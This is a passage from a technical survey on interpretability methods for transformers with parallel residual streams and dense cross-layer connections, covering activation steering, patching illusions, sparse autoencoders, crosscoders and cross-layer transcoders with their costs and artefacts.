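Under live routing, editing a source also changes how much of it readers receive. If an edit raises the score of a source with weight 0.01 by 3, its new weight is $0.01e^3/(0.99 + 0.01e^3) \approx 0.17$. A vector of length 10 in that source then reaches the reader with length 1.7 instead of 0.1, and the reader also receives 17 times as much of everything else in the source.

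This side effect should be easier to avoid than in mHC. A source's score depends on its component along the reader's query vector, and K3 has about 187 such queries (one per sublayer and one for the final read) in a space of 7,168 dimensions. Removing these directions from $v$ rules out less than 3% of the space, compared with about half for the routing maps of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A large $v$ would still lengthen the source and so reduce its score through normalisation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

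The table compares the places to edit. It follows from the equations and assumes the full version of Attention Residuals.

| Edit | What a later sublayer receives | Effect on routing over depth | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | $a_{i,l}\,v$, a different dose for each reader | Changes that source's score for every reader | One |
| Every source | $v$ once | Can change every score | One per source |
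| Each reader's mixed input | $v$ in full | None on that reader's own weights | One per reader |
| A reader's queries | No added content, but its heads attend to different tokens | None on that reader's own weights | One per head |
| A reader's values | A fixed vector in each head's output | None on that reader's own weights | One per head |

The last three edits reach other sublayers only through the edited sublayer's output, which becomes a new source. Editing each reader's input applies the intervention most evenly, but the edit has to be repeated across all the layers that produce the behaviour.

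### Queries, keys and values

DISCO adds separate vectors to the queries and values inside attention heads. The two edits do different things. A head's attention weights for a token sum to one, so adding $\alpha_v v$ to every value adds exactly $\alpha_v v$ to the head's output. Adding $\alpha_q q$ to the query multiplies the ratio of attention on token $i$ to attention on token $j$ by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha_q\,q \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d'}}\Big),$$

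where $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the tokens' keys and $d'$ is the width of the head. Attention moves towards tokens whose keys align with $q$. Adding the same vector to every key does nothing, because it shifts all the scores for a query equally and the softmax cancels the shift. (The derivation leaves out positional encoding.)

Torop and colleagues also prove that adding a difference-of-means vector to the normalised input of an attention sublayer is equivalent to steering its queries and values at the same strength. In their tests, text quality held up at query strengths three to eight times the value strengths. An edit to the shared input therefore has to be weak enough for the values, which may leave the queries under-steered.

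Sixteen tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B covered power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness. A version of DISCO came first in 13. In the clearest case, promoting corrigibility in Gemma, it scored 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.03 for steering the attention input and 1.56 without steering. Having three versions in the comparison improved DISCO's odds of coming first, but a single version, which steers both queries and values, came first in 7 of the 12 tests that promoted or suppressed a behaviour.

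MUDDFormer has separate mixtures for queries, keys and values, so one could edit a single vector of width $d$ for each of the three instead of editing every head. There seems to be no published test of this.

### Spreading one vector over depth

*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, by the independent researcher Zhao (2026), borrows the softmax over depth from Attention Residuals, but only to determine how much of a steering vector to add at each layer. Neither model in the paper, Qwen3.5-0.8B or Qwen3-0.6B, was trained with Attention Residuals. Both have ordinary residual streams, although most layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B use a form of linear attention.

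Adding a vector for a concise persona at the middle layer shortened answers to 35 Chinese prompts by an average of 18.9 characters, with three random seeds per prompt. Spreading the same total strength across layers shortened them by a further 18.6 characters ($p = 0.003$). Double counting can't explain the further shortening, because the total on the skip path is the same and the layers just after the middle receive less of the vector.

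It is less clear that the softmax causes the benefit. The main comparison used depth weights from an untrained query, so the benefit may come simply from spreading the vector across depths. A uniform split would have tested that. Training the weights raised the final layer's alignment with the vector from 0.027 to 0.283, but the main comparison doesn't include the trained version. On Qwen3-0.6B, the injection had no significant effect on length to begin with ($p = 0.22$).

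### Joint patching and the subspace illusion

Activation patching replaces activations with those from a run on a different prompt, and joint patching does this at several sites at once. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give an example in which an adjective and a verb both carry the sentiment of a film review. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

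The difference $E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$, where $E$ is the effect of patching the given sites, measures how two sites interact. It is zero if their effects add, and positive if one site can compensate for the other, as a backup sublayer does.

Patching only some of the sites mixes state from two runs and can move the output further than patching the complete state, which reproduces the other run's output exactly. In Pythia-410m, patching only the adjective and the verb at layer 14 moved the answer 120% as far as replacing the whole input did.

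Patching one direction instead of a whole activation can mislead in another way. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. Patching the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt 2$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. The patch works by using the variation in the disconnected coordinate $h_1$ to activate the dormant coordinate $h_2$, even though its success seems to show where the network stores $x$.

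They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, then describe one giving something to the other, and stop just before the recipient's name. They trained a direction in one feed-forward sublayer to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, while patching the sublayer's whole activation increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the sublayer's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

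Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see such effects as facts about distributed representations. They show that the test of removing the ignored part also flags $h_3$ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, because only 20% of its effect remains. They add that patching the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share such a task, so three contributions of this size could change the answer.

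The objection to the test seems right, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. But the comparison with the whole sublayer doesn't rely on that test. If patching the whole sublayer has no effect in the expected direction and patching part of it has a large one, the sublayer doesn't normally produce that effect on those prompts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. To first order, the effects of orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In six models of up to about one billion parameters, learned directions had significantly larger effects than whole activations at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the total excess. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained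 the directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of favouring the other run's answer.

Parallel streams can contain many such directions. The feed-forward sublayer in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its output doesn't depend on at least three quarters of the input dimensions. A read map in a four-stream model maps $4d$ numbers to $d$, so with frozen routing each sublayer's output also doesn't depend on three quarters of the stack's dimensions. Other sublayers may read some of those dimensions, which makes fully disconnected directions rarer. Even so, patching a direction learned on the stack could copy a property from a stream that a sublayer doesn't read into one that it does. Anyone who patches such a direction should therefore also patch the whole stack and compare the effects.

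### Controls

The usual control for steering is a random vector of equal norm. With several sites, the random vectors should also have the same pairwise cosines as the steering vectors. The sum of four independent random vectors of equal length is about twice as long as one of them, while the sum of four steering vectors of equal length with an average cosine of 0.65 is 3.4 times as long. Applying the same random rotation to all the steering vectors gives controls with the same lengths and cosines.

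A random direction is also a weak control, so vectors for unrelated personas are a useful second one. Zhao reports that vectors for other personas kept 94% to 99% of the matching vector's effect, but these percentages compare raw style scores, and a random direction reaches 93% on the same scale (0.657 against 0.704). Measured from the random direction's score, the other personas keep about 38% to 91% of the effect, with the highest figure for a persona called "extreme terse". The concise persona's vector is thus more specific than the reported range suggests.

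To find out which sites matter, one can test each site alone and then drop one at a time from the full intervention. Dropping a site also lowers the total strength, so it helps to repeat the test with the lost strength redistributed over the remaining sites. Even the best combinations may include sites that do little or nothing. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's search, among inputs that steering could still move, a third of the best layer triples for Llama and 61% of those for Aya included an inactive early layer. Such a layer added 0.02 points for Llama and 0.15 for Aya, compared with 8.0 and 7.3 for an active middle layer.

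Damage to unrelated text needs to be measured separately. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measure perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU over a range of strengths, which shows how much damage accompanies each reduction in toxicity. The measure of the target behavior can also hide damage. In Zhao's experiments, strengths above about 1.0 produced fragmented or empty answers, and at 1.5 the average length fell to 42 characters, which would look like success if the target were a concise persona. The norm of the activations is not a reliable warning either. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's worst case, the text became repetitive while the norm of the final residual vector stayed flat.

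Finally, one should separate the change inserted by hand from the model's response. Zhao found that simply adding the vector accounted for 123% of the rise in a concept's cosine at the injection layer, so the model's own computation slightly opposed it. From five layers later on, Zhao attributes the whole rise to the model. That is too generous in a residual stream, because the skip path still carries the added vector. The response before sublayer $j$ is what remains after subtracting everything inserted up to that point:

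$$r_j = (x'_j - x_j) - \sum_{i:\,l_i \le j}\alpha_i\,v_{l_i}.$$

With Attention Residuals, let $\delta_i$ be the vector added to source $i$ and $r_i$ the change in that source caused by earlier edits, so that $v'_i = v_i + \delta_i + r_i$. The change in a reader's input then splits exactly into three sums:

$$u'_l - u_l = \sum_i a_{i,l}\,\delta_i + \sum_i a_{i,l}\,r_i + \sum_i (a'_{i,l} - a_{i,l})\,v'_i.$$

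The first is the inserted dose, the second is the response of earlier sublayers, and the third is the change in routing. Because the store keeps the sources separate, we can also subtract $\delta_i$ from source $i$ after a chosen sublayer. Later readers then receive only the model's responses, which shows whether these responses are enough to sustain the behaviour.

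## Training sparse dictionaries across streams and layers

Unlike probes and steering vectors, a sparse dictionary can find features nobody thought to look for. But it has over 100,000 times as many weights as a linear probe on the same input, and in a model with parallel streams, the compute needed to train it depends heavily on which vectors it reconstructs.

### Five designs and their cost

A dictionary with $m$ features on a vector of width $D$ has about $2mD$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. With 65,536 features, a dictionary on the stacked streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has $2 \cdot 65{,}536 \cdot 16{,}384 \approx 2.1$ billion weights, while one on a single vector of width 4,096 has 0.54 billion. Training with the Adam optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, the stacked dictionary then takes up about 34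 gigabytes and the single-vector dictionary about 9.

The table compares five designs at one depth of this model, with 65,536 features per dictionary.

| Design | Weights | Sets of feature activations per token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder for each stream | 2.1 billion in total | Four, from unrelated features | Nothing links a feature in one stream to its copy in another |
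| One autoencoder on the stacked streams | 2.1 billion | One | Long streams dominate unless one rescales them |
| One autoencoder on the stream mean or the sublayer input | 0.54 billion | One | Misses whatever the average or the read map cancels |
| One autoencoder shared by all streams | 0.54 billion | Four, from the same features | Each feature has one direction for all streams |
| Crosscoder over the four streams | 2.1 billion | One | Can't show a feature changing streams from token to token |

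The shared autoencoder treats each stream's vector as a separate training example. This saves memory but not computation, because the autoencoder runs four times per token. The same autoencoder can also cover more layers without extra weights. A crosscoder over all four streams at all 86 sublayers would need 185 billion weights, about two thirds as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

If the number of features grew in proportion to the input's width, the stack would need 262,144 features and 8.6 billion weights. It probably doesn't need that many, because all the streams contain the same writes. Unrolling the mHC update gives

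$$x_{l,s} = x_0 + \sum_{k<l} w_{s,k}\,o_k,$$

where $s$ is the stream and $w_{s,k}$ combines sublayer $k$'s write weights with the later mixers. A feature that one sublayer writes therefore has the same direction in every stream and differs only in strength. If several sublayers each contribute a part of a feature, its direction can differ between streams, because each stream weights the parts differently. Four separate autoencoders would have to learn many of the same features four times over.

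### One dictionary for every layer

The shared design comes from work on layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the residual vectors from every layer of a transformer, repeating this for several Pythia models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They standardised the activations and usually kept the 32 strongest features for each vector. Sharing an autoencoder across layers hardly worsened reconstruction. At the first five layers of Pythia-70m, the shared autoencoder left 7% to 14% of the variance unexplained, the same range as five autoencoders trained on one layer each. An autoencoder trained only on the first layer left 68% unexplained at the fifth.

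Because the skip path preserves information, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active. They tested this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads across layers, using the variance of the layer number weighted by activation. Over the dataset, the average variance for one feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so most features were active at many layers. On a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over the dataset.

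If activity in a 24-layer model is spread evenly over depth and the typical ratios are 80% and 5%, the standard deviation of a feature's layer is about 6 layers over the dataset but only 1.4 layers on one token. The same feature might be active for a few layers around layer 6 on one token and for a few layers around layer 15 on another.

Two aspects of the method could make features seem to last for fewer layers than they do. A feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place counts as off. The autoencoder also gives each feature one fixed direction, so when a concept's direction changes between layers, another feature has to take over. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a learned linear map that brings each layer's activations closer to the final layer's coordinates. Features' activity on single tokens then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the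 same.

The same measurement on streams would show whether a feature occurs in all four at once or mostly in one at a time. The shared directions in mHC suggest that features spread more across streams than across layers, but nobody seems to have checked.

### The crosscoder and its penalty

Lawson and colleagues first tried concatenating the layers into one long vector and gave it up, partly because a single set of feature activations can't show at which layer a feature is active on a given token. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, took up the concatenated design and introduced the crosscoder. For activations $x_s$ at several sites $s$, it computes

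$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s W_{\text{enc}}^{s}\,x_s + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_s = W_{\text{dec}}^{s}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{s}.$$

All sites share the feature activations $f$, but each has its own decoder, so a feature can point in a different direction at every site. Training minimises

$$\sum_s \lVert x_s - \hat x_s\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_s \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{s}\rVert,$$

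where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{s}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector at site $s$.

The penalty multiplies each activation by decoder norms so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. Without the norms, training could halve every $f_i$ and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. An ordinary autoencoder can prevent this by fixing the length of its decoder columns, but a crosscoder can't fix the length at each site because the relative lengths are supposed to show how strongly a feature is present there.

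Lindsey and colleagues penalize the sum of a feature's decoder norms rather than the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. For a feature with norm 1 in each of four streams, the sum gives a penalty of 4, the same as for four one-stream features active together. The concatenated norm gives only $\sqrt{4} = 2$, which favors features that spread across streams. Using the sum removes that advantage, so site-specific features can survive training and the loss can be compared with the total loss of separate autoencoders.

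At a single depth, a crosscoder over four streams computes the same function as an autoencoder on the stacked streams, and the two differ only in training. An autoencoder that fixes the length of each decoder column jointly across the streams is more likely than a crosscoder to find features that span all of them.

### Results on ordinary models

In work they describe as preliminary, Lindsey and colleagues compared 18 separate autoencoders, one for each layer of a model, with a single crosscoder trained on all 18 layers. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss. Its main advantage was that it needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model with the same reconstruction error. Most features peaked at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and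 their directions drifted across layers even where their decoder norms stayed large.

Later results are less favourable. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder's squared reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 1.58 for single-layer autoencoders. Its single features also identified topics and other text properties less well, with an average F1 score of 51.2 against 64.8, although on GPT-2 Small the crosscoder scored slightly higher, at 67.6 against 65.7. These results may well be consistent with Lindsey and colleagues' favourable comparison, which held the total number of features fixed. If each of the eight single-layer autoencoders in *fmxcoders* also had 16,384 features, together they had eight times as many as the crosscoder.

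Demou and colleagues found that decoder norms made crosscoder features look spread over many more layers than their activations depended on. They set each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and recorded the relative change in a feature's activation. They then added up these changes and divided by the largest, which gives 1 for a feature that depends on a single layer and 8 for one that depends equally on all eight. The average on Pythia-410M was about 2, while the same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7.

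The remedy ties the weights of different layers through a low-rank factorisation and randomly hides 5% of the layer inputs during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled the dependence score and cut the reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. The factorisation alone did not raise the dependence score, but it gave higher F1 scores for identifying text properties than the combination did (74.3 against 68.1 on Pythia-410M), so the features' improvement at this task does not come from wider dependence on layers. Each result comes from a single training run.

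For parallel streams, the shared write directions suggest a simpler restriction. Feature $i$'s decoder vector for stream $s$ could be $c_{s,i}\,d_i$, where all four streams share the direction $d_i$ and each has its own strength $c_{s,i}$. The decoder would then need 4,100 numbers per feature instead of 16,384. This tied crosscoder is an untested proposal, and it would reconstruct features badly if their directions differ between streams.

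The largest public set of crosscoders is in *Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every model has autoencoders and transcoders at all layers, plus crosscoders over four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) with up to about a million features (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). These crosscoders are weakly causal: each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, so its activation can't depend on information the model has not yet computed at that depth. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests, crosscoders with this restriction needed dictionaries three to four times as large to match unrestricted ones. A crosscoder over streams at the same depth doesn't need the restriction, because those streams all exist at once.

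Gemma 3 has an ordinary residual stream, so these dictionaries cannot be applied directly to a multi-stream model, but the training method can. McDougall and colleagues normalise each layer separately and initialise the crosscoder from trained single-layer autoencoders, skipping features that resemble one already taken from an earlier layer. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their initial values. A stream crosscoder could similarly start from an autoencoder trained on the stream mean, which takes little compute to train, with its decoder directions copied into all four decoders.

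Dense cross-layer connections remove one of the main reasons to use a crosscoder across layers. In an ordinary transformer, a feature that persists on the skip path appears in every later layer's dictionary, and a crosscoder merges the copies. With Attention Residuals, each stored source contains only new writes, so there are no such copies to merge. A crosscoder can still find features that several sublayers build together. A crosscoder with 65,536 features over Kimi K3's nine sources would need 8.5 billion weights.

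### A crosscoder over four streams

Only Alimaskina and colleagues seem to have published dictionaries trained on parallel streams. They trained a crosscoder over the four streams of their main 12-layer model at each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They assigned each feature to the stream in which its decoder vector is longest. In the earliest layers, most features went to stream 3. From layer 4 onward, most went to stream 2, which also dominates reading, writing and activation norms in this model. They conclude that the dominant stream also holds most of the interpretable structure.

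The assignment rule could produce this result even if all streams held the same information. Suppose every stream is a scaled copy of one vector $z$, so $x_s = \kappa_s z$, with $\kappa_2 = 1.1$ and the other scales equal to 1. A feature with direction $d$ in $z$ then has the ideal decoder vector $\kappa_s d$ in stream $s$, which is longest in stream 2. The rule would assign every feature to stream 2 because of a 10% difference in length. In the real model, stream 2's vectors are far longer than those of the other streams in the deeper layers.

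Unequal vector lengths also affect which features the crosscoder learns. The loss sums squared errors, so the same relative error counts nine times as much in a stream whose vectors are three times as long. Training therefore favours features that help reconstruct the stream with longer vectors.

Normalising each stream before training removes both effects. Alimaskina and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and they don't report the sparsity method, dictionary size or reconstruction error. They may have followed Lindsey and colleagues, who normalise each layer separately, and someone could check their public code. Until then, the crosscoder result is weak evidence that features concentrate in stream 2. It agrees with the activation norms, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the norms alone might explain the result.

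They also measured the average angle by which a stream's activation turns from one token to the next. This measurement is less affected by this problem because multiplying the whole stream by a constant doesn't change the angle. Stream 2 had the smallest average angle in many layers. This suggests that its content does differ from that of the other streams, but it doesn't show how many features stream 2 holds.

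Measuring the streams' lengths at layers 0 and 2 would be another test of whether scale explains the pattern. Scale alone could explain the whole pattern, including the early dominance of stream 3, only if stream 3 is also the longest stream at those layers.

Even with normalised streams, assigning each feature only to the stream with the largest decoder norm exaggerates small differences. A feature with decoder norms of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 is present in all four streams, yet this method counts it only towards the first. It would be better to report each stream's share of the summed norms and to repeat Demou and colleagues' test, hiding one stream at a time. Peng and colleagues' model, which has no such dominant stream, would make a good second case.

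### Artefacts known from comparing models

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, with one decoder per model instead of one per stream. A feature whose decoder vector is near zero in one model looks specific to the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that most such features are spurious when training uses the penalty above. It identified two causes.

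The penalty can shrink a small decoder vector all the way to zero. Hold a feature's activation $f$ and direction fixed, and let $a$ be the decoder norm that would reconstruct its contribution to one stream perfectly. Training then chooses the norm $w$ that minimises $(a-w)^2f^2 + \lambda f w$, which is

$$w = \max\Big(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\Big).$$

If $\lambda/2f$ is 0.3, a feature with strengths of 1 in stream 2 and 0.25 in stream 0 gets norms of 0.7 and 0, so it looks exclusive to stream 2 even though it is also present in stream 0. Without normalisation, this happens more easily in streams with small activations, so differences in scale can look like specialisation.

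The other cause is splitting. One feature that writes to both models adds $f(\lVert d_A\rVert + \lVert d_B\rVert)$ to the sparsity penalty. Two features that are always active together, each writing to one model, add the same total. The loss is therefore no lower for the shared version, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features with identical directions.

They detect both problems by fitting a scale. For streams, one would take a feature that seems specific to stream 2, with activation $f_t$ on token $t$ and decoder vector $d$, and find the multiple of $f_t d$ that best fits some target $y_t$ from stream 0:

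$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_t f_t^2}.$$

A large $\beta$ means that the crosscoder has wrongly left the feature out if $y_t$ is stream 0's reconstruction error, or that other features are representing it instead if $y_t$ is stream 0's reconstruction. Whether $\beta$ is large is judged against the same fit on stream 2, where one first adds the feature's own contribution back to the error. The test should suit parallel streams well, since a feature written by one sublayer has the same direction in all of them.

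Minder and colleagues address this with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on decoder norms. With BatchTopK, most features that looked specific to the chat model really were. The researchers checked this by adding groups of features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the candidate features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. In the crosscoder with the penalty, ranking features by norm did not help identify those that closed more of the gap.

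Normalisation is still necessary with BatchTopK. It ranks activations after multiplying them by the summed decoder norms, so features in a stream with larger activations still have an advantage. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards the chat model.

Conversely, training favours shared features when a dictionary has too few features, because each shared feature reduces the error in both models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the remaining model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings. Reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features as explicitly shared, with a fifth to a tenth of the usual sparsity penalty, made most of the model-specific features interpretable. With four streams, training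 could favour shared features more strongly, because a fully shared feature can reduce the error by up to four times as much as a one-stream feature.

### Choosing a design and checking it

An autoencoder on the sublayer input is the natural choice for finding out what one attention or feed-forward block uses, and it is among the options that need the least compute. For features at one depth, an autoencoder shared by all normalised streams shows which streams hold a feature on each token. A BatchTopK crosscoder shows how a feature's direction and average strength differ between streams, and it can represent features whose direction changes. Separate autoencoders for each stream are mainly useful as a baseline for reconstruction.

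One could follow features over depth in mHC by training a crosscoder on the stream mean at a few layers. With four layers, the crosscoder would need 2.1 billion weights instead of the 8.6 billion needed to cover all streams, but it would miss anything that cancels out when the streams are averaged. Tracing how one feature causes another requires transcoders instead.

A crosscoder can also include different kinds of site. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trains one on both the residual stream and the normalised inputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers of a small model. The equivalent for mHC would train on the four streams and the sublayer input, to show which stream features are still present after the read map.

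Reconstruction quality should be reported separately for each stream, whatever the dictionary's design. If stream 2 has 90% of the total variance, a dictionary can explain 90% overall while reconstructing nothing in the other three. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example to follow in its comparison of language models. It centres each model's activations, divides them by a single factor so that their total variance is 1, and reports the explained variance for each model separately.

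Explained variance doesn't show whether the unreconstructed part of the activations matters to the model, so the usual second check is to replace the activations with their reconstruction during the forward pass and measure the increase in loss. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports both this increase and the percentage of loss recovered relative to setting the activations to zero. In mHC the raw increase is the safer measure, because zeroing all streams also removes the token's contribution to the routing weights and makes the baseline loss unusually high.

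With parallel streams, one should run the splice twice, once with frozen routing and once with live routing. The frozen run measures the damage from errors in the content alone. In the live run, small errors along the routing directions can also change how everything else is routed. If the loss is much higher with live routing, the dictionary is missing information that the routing depends on, even if it reconstructs most of the variance.

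Losses measured with a dictionary's reconstruction spliced in are comparable only between sites of the same kind. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream autoencoders raised the loss more than those on sublayer outputs, though both left about the same share of variance unexplained. An error in a sublayer input should likewise raise the loss less than one in the full stack of streams, because the skip path still carries the correct streams past that sublayer. To splice in a dictionary trained on the stream mean, one can add the reconstruction error $\hat m_l - m_l$ to every stream, which replaces the mean with its reconstruction and preserves the differences between streams.

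Finally, some features stop activating during training and waste their share of the weights. Lawson and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't been active in the last 10 million tokens. They try to revive dead features by adding a small loss term that trains them to predict the remaining reconstruction error. In an autoencoder shared by all streams, a feature counts as alive even if it is active in only one of them, so counting dead features for each stream is also useful. In a crosscoder, all streams share the activation, so hiding one stream at a time is the better way to find out which streams a live feature depends on.

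## Tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders

A sparse dictionary shows which features are active at a site, but not how one feature produces another. A feed-forward sublayer lies between any two dictionaries on the residual stream, and a single feature typically involves many of its neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders replace the sublayer's computation with sparse features, so researchers can trace influence from one feature to the next. In an ordinary transformer, the strength of a direct link between two features is a dot product. Parallel streams and dense cross-layer connections multiply that dot product by a factor that depends on the two sublayers and, in most designs, on the token.

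### From transcoders to cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the sublayer input $u_l$ and predicts the sublayer output $o_l$:

$$f_l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,u_l + b_{\text{enc}}^{l}), \qquad \hat o_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\,f_l + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}.$$

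JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged.

Predicting the output from the input is harder than copying the output, but it doesn't seem to make the dictionary worse. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained matched transcoders and autoencoders on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], and in all six settings the transcoders balanced sparsity against error as well as the autoencoders or slightly better. (That model's "double-stream" blocks handle image tokens and text tokens separately and are unrelated to hyper-connections.) *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, have more interpretable features than autoencoders that damage the model's predictions equally.

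Suppose feature $s$ in one layer has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_t$. The skip path delivers $a_s d_s$ to the later layer, so $s$ directly contributes $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to $t$, apart from normalisation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains that this works because transcoder outputs add to the residual stream. The activation $a_s$ depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed after training.

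Transcoders trained separately on each layer often find the same feature in many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) connects this to the growth of the residual stream, because a model must keep amplifying any early write it needs later. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, the paper's per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features representing Copenhagen.

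A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge such a chain into one feature. The feature reads the input of one feed-forward sublayer and has a separate decoder vector for that sublayer and for each later one:

$$\hat o_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\,f_k + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimise

$$\sum_l \lVert \hat o_l - o_l\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\rVert\,f_{l,i}\big),$$

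where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $l$ into one long vector. Since $\tanh$ levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a decoder vector for its own layer and every later one, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder blocks, or 946 for 43 layers. With 65,536 features per layer at the width of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these blocks would hold 254 billion weights and the encoders another 12 billion, for a total close to the model's own 284 billion. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 23 billion weights in total.

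### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Putting every reconstruction $\hat o_l$ in place of the real output $o_l$ gives a replacement model, which still runs the original attention sublayers. Its errors compound, because each layer of the CLT receives inputs that earlier reconstructions have already altered. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in three steps:

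1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and every reconstruction error $o_l - \hat o_l$.
2. Put the CLT in place of the feed-forward sublayers and add the recorded errors back as constants.
3. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

The local model then reproduces the original output exactly, although it may use a different mechanism. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the feature thresholds, so apart from these, features affect each other linearly.

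An attribution graph records these effects. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{k} (d_s^{\,k})^\top J_{k \to t}\,e_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,k}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $k$, and $k$ runs from the layer of $s$ to the last layer before $t$. The matrix $J_{k\to t}$ adds up all routes between the two places, along the skip path and through attention heads with frozen patterns. Apart from any bias terms, the edges into a feature sum exactly to its activation before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

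The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers inverted the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The estimate of the size stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as if the model were adding 9 and 9.

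Such interventions are necessary because a graph describes the local replacement model rather than the original model. They confirm less than they appear to, because with attention frozen, a direct edge follows from the linear arithmetic, and changing $s$ will almost certainly change $t$. The informative test is whether the effects downstream of $t$ match the graph.

### How accurate the graphs are

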